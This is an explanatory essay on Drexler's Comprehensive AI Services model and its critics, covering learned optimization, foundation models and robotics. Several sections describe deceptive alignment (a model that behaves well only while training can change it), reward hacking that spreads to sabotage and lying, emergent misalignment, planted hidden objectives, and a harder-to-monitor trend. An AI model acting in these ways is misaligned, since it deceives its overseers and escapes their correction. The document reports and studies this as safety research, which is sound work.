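Drexler had shared drafts for two years, so some of the report's first readers already had objections. Shah's summary appeared on 8 January 2019, according to *Comprehensive AI Services*, a reading list on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ngo's comments and the reviews by Peter McCluskey and Robin Hanson came out between then and mid-February, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about the report in August. Several of these readers expected services to come first but doubted they would stay ahead of general agents.

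### How long services would last

Shah thought services would come first because structured methods tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But Shah also took recent AI research to show that end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once from raw input to final output, usually works better than building a system from separately designed stages. It had already done so in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Shah therefore expected a single agent to do better than services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

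Shah and Drexler then discussed two questions by email. They disagreed about whether future systems would be modular and transparent or opaque and integrated. Shah expected integrated systems to replace services gradually as computing power, data and model size grew. They were closer on whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals, and Drexler could be right about most systems' goals even if those systems were not modular. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that even opaque systems would specialize in bounded tasks and not search widely for long-term plans, but still worried that training might produce hidden goals.

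One commenter doubted that developers had to choose between modules and integration. A text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator might be separate services that use a single language model, and each could send its errors back to improve that model. Shah broadly agreed but warned that the internal language the services shared would become harder for people to read. Drexler's controls depend on people being able to see what passes between services.

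Shah considered CAIS more likely than any other single scenario for advanced AI, though not more likely than all the others combined. Shah reasoned that CAIS extends existing trends, while most of the others need something new.

McCluskey was about 50 percent confident that CAIS and a normal degree of vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. His main doubt was whether relatively responsible organizations would develop CAIS well before anyone else had equally powerful AI. In a comment on Shah's summary, he called this plausible but one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. He also wondered whether a stranger could assemble a dangerous agent from publicly available AI services. A combination of a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover did not sound dangerous to him, but he wanted better evidence than a few minutes spent looking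 for risks.

Wei Dai found arguments in Drexler's report that AGI agents would not arrive before comprehensive services, but almost none that they would arrive much later. Dai suggested that a developer in a hurry could build an AGI agent as soon as a good planning service existed, by feeding its output straight to machines. Shah replied that Drexler would not call this system an AGI agent, because its goal would depend on each request. Shah also conceded that Drexler's arguments on timing were not strong enough to convince everyone.

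Alexander, who admired Bostrom's book, reviewed the report in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019). He compared AI with physical technology: evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. He also noted that Bostrom's agent was far from the AI of 2019. He wrote that a paperclip maximizer built with existing methods would study records of how people had obtained paperclips and give its plans to a person, who would make paperclips 10 percent more effectively. Because Bostrom's agent would do better, Alexander expected pressure to build it eventually. He knew that Drexler disagreed but did not understand why.

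Three questions still confused Alexander. The first was whether a system that could plan a defence against nuclear attack would stay free of goals. Drexler called even this a service, but there are few past examples to learn from, so the task seems to need common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. The second was whether agents might be easier to train than services. If developers let AI systems practise in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo practised Go against itself, the process would resemble evolution and might produce similar drives. The third was whether thinking well requires some agency, since people constantly choose what to look at, what to read and whom to ask.

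Alexander misread the model when he wrote that automating every part of AI research would be a "weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose first. Drexler considered nearly complete automation a natural consequence of progress in AI. Alexander's review therefore describes slower change than the report does. He reached no firm conclusion, and friends who read his draft still thought Bostrom was right. He was most bothered that he had not thought of Drexler's position in 2014, because it now seemed like common sense.

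Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, the forum where Shah's summary appeared, called the report one of the most interesting things written in the past year on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He later said that the intuitions behind CAIS were not very good for modelling AGI, but that the report had still moved the discussion forward.

### Human choices as part of the system

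Drexler wrote in his preface that problems about what AI systems might choose to do seemed relatively tractable, and that this drew attention to what humans might choose to do with the systems' capabilities. Dai worried that this would give developers an excuse, because they could tell themselves that comprehensive services were coming anyway and that how people used them was someone else's problem. Dai preferred to ask how to design the whole system of people and AI to minimize total risk.

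People can also make disastrous choices without meaning any harm. Dai expected AI to put them in situations very different from those in which their values and judgement developed. Measures against criminal misuse would not help with such mistakes. Drexler had told Dai that two problems of this kind were "critically important", but by Dai's count the report gave them only three short paragraphs.

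Shah was more hopeful, and suggested services that would warn people about disruptive technologies, uncertain values or their own blind spots. Dai asked how anyone would build them, since there are few past cases to train on and a narrow system could easily miss the consequences of something new. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have created many risky technologies. The reasoner could also replace many of the narrow services.

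Shah had no detailed answer, but compared CAIS to a tree in which hard tasks divide into easier ones that existing services can do. Dai replied that the services most important for safety might be near the top of the tree. People would then have the simpler services first, and restricting access to them in the meantime would be hard. Shah agreed. A service that writes persuasive messages, for example, may be much easier to build than one that can tell whether the messages have damaged a reader's judgement.

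### The exchange of 2022

By 2022, large language models had made it easier to argue that a single system could be general. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) looked for insights powerful enough to solve alignment, comparable to Einstein's insight that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. One candidate was the claim that developers will train models on bounded tasks and combine them to do more complex ones, which Ngo took to be the core of CAIS. Ngo thought this claim "dramatically underrates the importance of general intelligence" and the gains from making single models larger.

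Drexler answered in the comments that CAIS is a way of thinking about how to implement general intelligence, "not a substitute for it". He added that he had never proposed it as a solution to alignment. CAIS suggests that alignment problems will arise in a different setting from the one people had assumed, and that some are easier there and others harder.

His definition of CAIS supports this, but it does not answer Ngo's point about single models, which concerns the best way to implement general intelligence. Drexler accepted that language models should change people's expectations, but he was still not persuaded that the knowledge and skills of a whole society would end up in one "undifferentiated blob of computation". Another reader, who worked on safety-critical systems, thought the previous three years supported Drexler's view, since AI had surpassed people at Go and other tasks without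 general intelligence.

Drexler also rejected the search for a single insight. Spaceflight was a hard problem, and engineers solved it by improving and combining many components. Improving a rocket does not make its faults harder to find. In Ngo's view, however, the optimization that makes an AI system generally intelligent also tends to make it misaligned, so an alignment proposal can look like progress while its flaw becomes harder to find.

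### The research Drexler asked for

Drexler wanted much more work on approval models. He credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the idea of learning about human approval from the written record. Drexler suggested finding a model's weak points by inviting the public to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, then training it on those it got wrong. The model would also have to represent disagreement, including people's disapproval of what others want. He thought approval might be fairly easy to define for a self-driving car but perhaps impossible for a task that affects human affairs broadly.

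An imperfect model could still be useful if it helped a service decide when to ask. Drexler expected it to be better at predicting that people would care about an action than at predicting whether they would approve. Suppose a service estimates a 90 percent chance that its client would approve of an action. If an unwanted action means a loss of 100 points, acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, so the service should ask if the question takes up only 5 points' worth of the client's time. If an unwanted action means a loss of only 20 points, the expected loss is 2 points and the service should act without asking. The service needs a good estimate of the loss from a mistake, and predicting whether the client would care about the action helps it make one.

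Drexler also called for research on structured systems, which are built from many parts with different tasks. Safety researchers had mostly studied single, unstructured agents. He thought this led them to ask how to divide an imaginary all-purpose machine, when real developers start with components and combine them. He wanted to know when combined components would behave badly, how end-to-end training could fit inside a larger structure, and what would tempt developers to break safety guidelines.

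The guidelines could start with what good engineers already did, such as trying out families of designs, testing systems on bounded tasks before release and keeping them modular. Drexler said that AI research in 2019 posed no catastrophic risk, so such rules would impose little burden. Their main value would be to get developers and safety researchers working together before harder questions arose. He also expected warnings, since small failures usually come before large ones, as small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did.

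The theory of rational agents would still be useful because people will want some systems that plan and act. Theorists could study which combinations of agent and task lead to the dangers Bostrom described, how to write a bounded task as a utility function, and how competition might produce strategic behaviour in systems nobody designed as agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler emphasized that he had meant to add to research on agents, not replace it.

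One reader of Shah's summary saw a reason to fund bounded services even if agents would eventually do better, because this would divert money and researchers from unbounded agents. Shah found the strategic question hard and had no strong opinion. One difficulty for the argument for funding services is that Drexler himself expects advanced services to make dangerous agents easier to build.

### The open agency model

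Drexler returned to structured systems in 2023 with a design for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, divides the work that a single agent would do internally among separate roles. For a factory, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. People describe the goal, the budget and perhaps some earlier examples. Several generative models, which produce varied outputs in response to a prompt, write different plans.
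2. Other systems compare the plans and look for faults. A badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.
3. People choose a plan with the critics' help. Most of the plans go no further.
4. Different agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with its own task, schedule and budget.
5. Independent systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan if necessary.

One system has to pass the plan to another, so the plan exists in a form that others can read, whereas a single agent could keep its plan hidden. The goal is only a prompt, so people can change it without overcoming an agent's resistance. Drexler also hoped the arrangement would tolerate faults, so that systems that usually do roughly what people intend could be good enough.

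Using several critics provides fault tolerance only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious hidden flaw and each critic misses 20 percent of such flaws. If three critics make independent mistakes, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the flaws, and about one plan in 1,250 gets through with a flaw. If they all miss the same flaws, one plan in 50 gets through with a flaw, the same as with a single critic.

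Nate Soares had told Drexler that dividing AI into services would either leave out the heart of intelligence or put enough general intelligence into one part to bring back the whole alignment problem. Drexler's 2023 design avoids the first objection because it does not depend on keeping the parts weak. He wrote that one large, highly capable model could fill any or all of the roles, since dividing the labour does not require dividing the competence. The second objection remains, and it is more serious if one model fills every role, because the planner and its critics may then share blind spots and any hidden goals.

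Readers also disagreed about how much of the work people would do. One feared that an organization with so many human decisions would be too slow to stop a hostile AI. Another answered that AI could evaluate the plans by predicting people's preferences, and that the whole process could run in real time on 10 to 20 times the usual hardware. That version would be faster but would remove the human choice that distinguishes the design from an automated planner. The first reader also asked what the model added beyond giving an organization AI tools. Drexler had said that people often used AI this way already, and that he was arguing that the pattern would scale.

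### What developers took up

The reward model is the closest match to an approval model in wide use. It predicts how people would rate an AI system's output, and developers use it to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer. The technique predates the report, which cites 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used predicted approval to teach a system difficult tasks. Drexler proposed broader models that would learn from law, history and fiction as well as from direct ratings, and that could check a system's plans while it was in use.

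Developers have also begun using AI to help criticize AI systems. Drexler had proposed using AI to look for dangerous plans and warn people about them, and by 2026 OpenAI was using automated investigators to examine suspicious activity during training. The leading companies have followed his preference for structured systems less closely, and use general coding agents for work he expected many specialized tools to do.

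The original basis for Drexler's guidelines no longer holds. He could ask for rules that placed little burden on researchers because he thought their work was harmless, but in 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested new safeguards. Work on agents has come closer to what he asked for, for example in the 2021 theorems on power-seeking that Shah co-wrote.

The open agency model has mostly influenced safety researchers. Drexler wrote that interest in it was growing, and forum posts continued to link to it until at least January 2026, including one from 2025 on whether people can safely automate alignment research.

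## Hidden goals inside trained services, from 2019

Shah had worried that training might give some services hidden goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explained how that might happen. Drexler and others commented on their drafts.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what people optimize a system to do and what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but the cap does not search for ways to do so. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans to find ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares thousands of lines of play is an optimizer, and programmers normally write its search themselves. In learned optimization, training produces a model that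 searches because searching helps with the task, whether or not anyone intended it.

Such a model involves two objectives. The base objective is the score the training algorithm uses to adjust the model. The model's own search uses an acquired objective, which nobody wrote down.

### How the two objectives come apart

Suppose developers train a program to find the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. A program that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would earn the same score, so training could produce either. In a maze with a blue door and red furniture, the second program will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

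Training may even favour the wrong objective if that objective is simpler or takes less computation to use. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet they ended up disliking pain. Disliking pain is easier to act on, because a child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of having children twenty years later.

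A more worrying possibility is a model that behaves well only while training can still change it. In one toy example, training rewards a program for reaching corner A of a grid, but the program's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It gets five attempts, and its developers can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, they change its goal and it never reaches B again, whereas going to A twice lets it reach B on the remaining three attempts. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and it could lead to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

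For this to happen, the model's goal must extend beyond the next round of adjustment. The model must also have some information about how training scores it, and must predict that the threat of modification will end.

Two of Drexler's controls could make these conditions less likely, but a third could help meet one of them. If every job starts from the same state, training is less likely to produce a goal that spans many jobs. Restricting information could keep a service from learning how its developers score it. But releasing a fixed version creates a definite point after which training can no longer change the model.

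A system trained on a bounded task may not learn a bounded goal, which could undermine the services model. A developer can end a maze task when the system reaches a red door, but if the system has learned the goal of reaching red things, that goal need not have an end point. Drexler's argument that a bounded service has little use for power would then apply to the task but not to the system performing it.

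### Whether narrow tasks prevent it

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that narrow tasks make learned optimization less likely, and cite Drexler's services as one way to keep tasks narrow. Their reasoning compares two places where the work of finding good behaviour can happen. Training can do it in advance, or the model can do it while running. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities:

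work per situation = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Here *P* is the total work that training can do, and *N* is the number of situations that each need different behaviour. The model does *x* bits of search in each situation, and *f*(*x*) is the work training must do to produce a model that can search that well.

Suppose the training budget *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of search ability takes 50 bits of training. A model that uses the whole budget for search has 20 bits of search ability, however many situations it faces. A model that does no searching has 100 bits of prepared behaviour for each situation if there are 10, but only 5 if there are 200. With these numbers, the searching model does better once there are more than 50 situations. A service that does one thing in familiar conditions should therefore need to search less than a general agent.

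Hubinger and colleagues admit that the formula is a toy model, and they give a case where training on a narrow task could still produce a general program. A program that can solve any maze is shorter than the list of turns through one long maze, so training that strongly favours short programs may produce the general solver even if it only uses one maze. In 2019 they had no example of a dangerous learned optimizer, and said that existing systems did not produce such optimizers.

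### Drexler's answers

Drexler's general answer is that pressure for efficiency will leave a well-optimized component "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This pressure works against a model that spends effort working out whether it is still in training, but not against the maze program that heads for red things, because that program does no unnecessary work. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to make learned search less likely. They also expect it to favour crude substitute goals in any model that does search, because such goals are quicker to apply.

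He also relies on limiting the information that systems receive. A system can play Go at a world-class level without any information that it is playing a game, and a translation system can work without any information that people requested its output. Hubinger and colleagues agree that developers should restrict what a model can learn about its own training, but they doubt how far this is possible. For instance, a program that forecasts technology shares might need news about AI, which could also include information about the program's own situation.

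Drexler's most ambitious answer is a scheme for a situation in which prevention has already failed. He proposed it in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) and gave a shorter version in the 2019 report. He assumes that developers have opaque AI systems that can build better AI systems, that the developers don't trust these systems, and that the systems will be used anyway because of commercial pressure. The developers then give the untrusted systems the bounded task of building the most compact program that can still learn almost anything. Drexler calls this program a learning kernel.

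The process would run roughly as follows:

1. Developers go back to saved copies from before the systems became worrying, and develop several different versions from there.
2. The versions compete to write compact kernels.
3. Developers train each kernel on demonstration tasks such as translation, vision, theorem proving and spacecraft design. They reject any kernel that cannot learn them well enough.
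4. The most compact kernel that passes becomes the starting point for new services. Developers teach each copy one specialty, using material they have chosen and recorded.

Drexler expects the competition to remove facts about the world from the kernels. Vocabulary, for example, takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. It also can't be derived, since logic and mathematics don't determine whether the dictionary should be Chinese or English. A specific plan for acting in the world would need many such facts, so it should disappear with them.

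### How compactness is scored

A kernel's score combines its length with the resources needed to train it up to the required standard, and the lowest score wins:

score = length in bits + *w* × resources used

The length is the number of bits in a compressed file from which a computer can rebuild the kernel. The weight *w* converts resources into bits. Suppose kernel A has 10 million bits and needs 1,000 hours of computing to learn the tasks. Kernel B includes a dictionary that adds 2 million bits but saves 100 hours.

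| Bits per hour (*w*) | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 million | 12.9 million | A |
| 30,000 | 40.0 million | 39.0 million | B |

The dictionary stays if an hour of running time counts for more than 20,000 bits of length. Drexler therefore weights length heavily and penalizes resource use only enough to rule out absurdly slow kernels.

The scheme can remove unwanted content only if the demonstration tasks don't require it. Drexler's list of possible tasks includes strategic planning, which is close to the ability that worries people most. The length measure must also count everything. In 2015 Drexler considered letting a kernel call on a library of ready-made, opaque algorithms, each of which would add only an index number to the kernel's measured length, so anything hidden in the library would barely count toward that length.

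An untrusted system might also hide a plan inside a structure that the kernel needs. Drexler replies that a competitor can replace the structure with a new, simpler one, so nobody has to understand the old one to get rid of it. This works only if at least one capable competitor is really trying to win.

A short goal is the hardest content to remove, because a goal such as "go to red things" takes very few bits, while a dictionary takes millions. Hubinger and colleagues argue that favouring short descriptions makes learned optimization more likely, because a compact search procedure can replace a long list of behaviours. They also expect some wrong goals to be shorter than the right one. The competition Drexler describes would therefore remove knowledge but might also select for search.

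The stronger part of Drexler's case is that a kernel with no information about the world lacks what it would need to plan. But this protection weakens as developers teach the kernel about the world, and the teaching is itself a training process that could produce new hidden goals. Drexler proposed more controls for this stage, including a second round of compression after teaching. He reported no experiments on any of this, and in 2019 he offered the scheme as an example rather than a prescription.

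### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Experiments since 2025 have tested a simpler version of the assumption, that training on a narrow task changes behaviour only on that task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general chatbot model, by training it further on 6,000 examples containing insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now called emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash.

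Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The control used the same code presented as material for a security course, which mostly removed the effect.

Nadaf argues that fine-tuning strengthens a reckless character that the model can already represent. Nadaf gave a general model with 14 billion parameters the same text after descriptions of a reckless speaker and a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up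 to 45.4 percent of the time. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. When Nadaf repeated the code experiment, the model trained on the security-course version misbehaved at least as often as the one trained on plain insecure code, so the original control did not work at this scale.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model's character changes. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by 52.5 percent on average. On this account, bad behaviour spreads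 far beyond the fine-tuning data but tends to weaken with distance from it.

The effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful or faulty datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on good answers to the same prompts. They scored each increase in bad answers as a share of the largest increase possible, so a model that went from 20 percent bad answers to 60 percent would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, and the comparison models stayed near zero. Model size made no clear difference. The lowest-scoring model may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual design. The highest-scoring model also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score.

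Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well with fewer side effects on the model's behavior elsewhere.

### Rewards and planted objectives

In these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples, but in late 2025 Anthropic studied a case closer to ordinary development. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by making a test report success when the program does not work. A model that learned to do this could also start to deceive and sabotage.

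Strictly forbidding the tricks made matters worse, plausibly because a model rewarded for a forbidden trick also gets practice in breaking rules. The security-course control is consistent with this explanation, since the implied intent seemed to matter as well as the behaviour. In the services model, a flaw in how developers score one bounded task can therefore affect a model's conduct on others.

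None of this proves learned optimization, because a model can give vicious advice without searching for ways to achieve anything. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a language model to test whether investigators could find it. Three of four teams found it without being told what it was. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others could also study its internals and training data. This result supports inspection by developers, but it is weaker evidence about inspection by customers who rent a service, or about objectives that arise by accident. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models are becoming harder to monitor, so inspection may also become more difficult.

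### What remains open about small models

All the fine-tuning experiments began with general language models. Even the smallest that Domingues and colleagues tested, with 4 billion parameters, could discuss crime, medicine and politics before fine-tuning. Giving a general model a narrow task is not enough to make it a narrow system, so Drexler's claim that a system will lack abilities far from its task does not apply to services built this way.

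By contrast, a small network trained from the start on one task, such as labeling X-rays, has no way to recommend a crime, and it probably represents nothing like a reckless adviser for training to strengthen. It could still learn the wrong objective, as the maze program did, but it would have fewer means of pursuing it. The fine-tuning experiments do not address how often such networks learn to search at all, or whether compressing them makes this more likely.

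## Foundation models and the case for specialized services, from 2020

In 2019 Drexler expected most services to run on networks like the X-ray labeller, each built for its own kind of task. He thought it would be surprising if any single network design were best for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

Developers have since moved a long way toward general-purpose models. They make a foundation model by pretraining, in which a large network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast and varied collection, often with images as well. Recipes, proofs and court judgments each take different knowledge to predict, so the network learns some of each. A developer can then fine-tune the model on examples of one task, or prompt it by describing the task in words each time. Prompting leaves the network unchanged, so the same model can translate a letter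 and then correct a computer program.

A foundation model that translates can also plan a route. According to NASA, the Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another world on 8 and 10 December 2025. Anthropic's Claude models, which also translate, chose the waypoints from the same images and data that human planners use. Drexler had written that an efficient translation system would never plan a route. Strictly speaking, his claim is still true, because he was describing a system optimized for translation alone, and Claude contains a great deal that a translator doesn't need. But he was wrong about which kind of system developers would find worthwhile to build.

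### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this criticism in 2023. He had read the report as saying that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing as possible, and that automation would spread slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive, though he acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this. Training from scratch was affordable in 2018, when most training runs were small, but it is very wasteful if good performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

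In Barnett's example, automating any one task with its own model costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Separate models | One model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

The first task costs the same either way, but the second costs a thousandth as much with the general model. Companies could therefore go quickly from automating almost nothing to almost everything. Barnett called this one big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted, though it did not require a single agent that takes over the world. He added that generality comes in degrees, so people could still debate how sudden the change would be.

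Barnett also expected only a few firms to supply foundation models, because they cost so much to train. The services built on them could still specialize, since smaller models are cheaper to run. A developer might compress a translation model heavily, but a model that did a chief executive's job would probably need to keep all its breadth.

In the 2019 report's discussion of agents that learn in human-like environments, Drexler notes that extracting and refining skills from a trained system can be easier than learning them from experience alone. This is close to fine-tuning, but he did not base the rest of his model on it.

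### The general learner debated in 2019

Some readers of Shah's summary had already discussed how a general learning method would affect the services model. Shah thought an AGI agent could arrive before comprehensive services if researchers found "the one true learning algorithm". A commenter replied that being general and having goals are probably independent, so developers could put the same excellent algorithm into every service without making the services more like agents. The commenter's example was classification programs, which had grown steadily more accurate without developing a goal of taking over neighbouring servers for extra computing power.

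Shah mostly agreed, but expected somebody to build an AGI agent anyway. If the algorithm for one were discovered early, services would not yet have captured most of the economic benefits, so an agent would still have a lot to offer.

Pretraining needs enormous amounts of data, so it is not a perfect learning algorithm. But it produced general models while the range of services still had large gaps, and companies soon began building agents with them, as Shah's reasoning would suggest. The commenter's point also holds, because a general model can translate a letter without any goal beyond the translation.

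### Services as roles

Looking back at his report in 2023, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, and that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He still thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well, and wrote that "generality facilitates specialization". A single technology now offered translation, summaries, medical answers and code as distinct services, and developers adapted it to each with fine-tuning and prompts.

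The 2019 report gives him some support. It recommends choosing a behaviour first and then asking how to implement it. On this reading, a service is a role, and one model can fill thousands of them.

But Drexler gave up some of the report's claims about implementation. He had argued that packing every ability into one system only hides the complexity. In 2023 he conceded that language models undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

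The change matters most for safety, because a general model working as a translator keeps all its other abilities. Drexler acknowledged that someone can prompt a language model with no goals of its own to play a system that plans world conquest. He relied on fine-tuning and prompts for short, separate tasks to keep a model in its role, and described the result as "flawed, but bounded".

So in his reply he still claims that bounded services can organize general ability, but he changes what the bounds are. Developers can still limit a role's time, memory and access to other systems, but they can no longer count on the model lacking the knowledge to do something else.

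Developers also have to test each role separately. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and the models often simply misunderstood their surroundings. Even so, a company that had tested a model only as an adviser would know little about its safety as a robot controller.

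### General models in control of robots

Robotics should suit specialized models, because controlling a robot requires fast, precise movements that text hardly describes. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts how language models came into the field. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used one to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, while other software moved the robot. The next year, Google researchers further trained a general text-and-image model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it produced gripper positions itself. Such vision-language-action models became a standard kind of robot specialist. Because they start from a general model, they are poor evidence for training each service from scratch.

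In July 2026, Anthropic found that general models still mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained to do so. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was briefly the top-rated model on the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialized models such as π0.5. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model beat existing methods by wide margins, although its success still depended heavily on the task.

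A test of humanoid control shows how uneven these abilities are. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practiced each of ten simulated tasks five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Barnett's example assumes that a general model can be adapted to every task with little effort, but that has not yet worked for these two tasks.

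Specialists are also still better at difficult movements. According to Wallstreetcn's report on the RoboColiseum contest (2026), four leading general models scored far above specialized ones at spatial understanding and following instructions, but all four lost to a specialist on jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognized a pot but held it awkwardly until instructed to use the handles. *VICTR* (2026) likewise describes Astra as a capable planner and physical execution as the bottleneck. But *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) points out that specialists are limited by what their robot training covered and often do badly on unfamiliar tasks.

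Some researchers therefore combine the two. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot had Astra correct the target and bring the gripper into position before π0.5 took over. Together they succeeded on 48 percent of the RoboDojo tasks tested. This division of labour is much like the one Drexler imagined, except that one of the two services is a general model.

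Practical limits may preserve such arrangements for a while. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, which would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) put the cost at about $5 per attempt at a task.

### The case for small specialists

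Medicine offers some of the best evidence that specialized systems are useful. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists using AI built to read mammograms detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it. The trial compared the system only with doctors, so it doesn't show whether a general model could do as well. But trials like this take years, and a hospital can't assume that the result applies to another model, or even to the next version of the same one. A narrow system that rarely changes is easier to test this way.

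Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that running models now uses more energy than training them, and that general models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise formal structures. They propose "societies" of small models, each expert in one field, with another small model as the orchestrator. If a client asked about a new drug, the orchestrator would send the legal questions to one expert and the biochemistry to another, and the experts would reconcile their findings. Developers could replace one expert without retraining the rest.

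Each expert would learn partly from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. Suppose the graph records that drug A blocks an enzyme that breaks down drug B. A program can use these facts to generate a question about what happens when a patient takes both drugs, and check the answer, that drug B builds up, against the graph. It can produce many such problems without relying on another language model to be right.

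This is very close to CAIS, and Ngo's objection about the overseer also applies to it. A small orchestrator has to divide up problems that it could not solve itself, and detect when two experts have misinterpreted each other's outputs. The experts also have to remain better than general models that keep improving.

General models have also adopted some specialization. In a mixture-of-experts network, such as the translation system by Shazeer and colleagues, only a few components process each piece of text. If a network has 100 components with a billion parameters each and uses four at a time, it uses only 4 billion of the components' 100 billion parameters for each piece. This reduces the computing advantage of separate small models. It helps less on a phone or a robot, which would still have to store all 100 components.

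### When general ability is cheap

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, 750 times less.

A specialist has to save enough in use to repay the cost of building it:

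questions needed = cost of building the specialist / (general model's cost per question − specialist's cost per question)

Suppose a specialized service costs $50,000 to build and test, and nothing to run. If the general model costs 30 cents a question, the specialized service pays for itself after about 167,000 questions. If the general model's price falls to 0.04 cents, that takes 125 million questions. Few companies have that many questions of one kind, so for most small jobs the fall in price removes the economic reason to specialize.

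A popular translation service may still handle enough requests to justify its own model, and building specialists gets cheaper as coding agents take over the work. Epoch's figure is for a fixed level of ability, so it doesn't show how the price of the best available performance has changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $3.26 a task, about 60 percent more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score as Astra but cost $7.63 a task. A specialist that matches such models on one task can save a lot of money, at least until a cheaper general model catches up.

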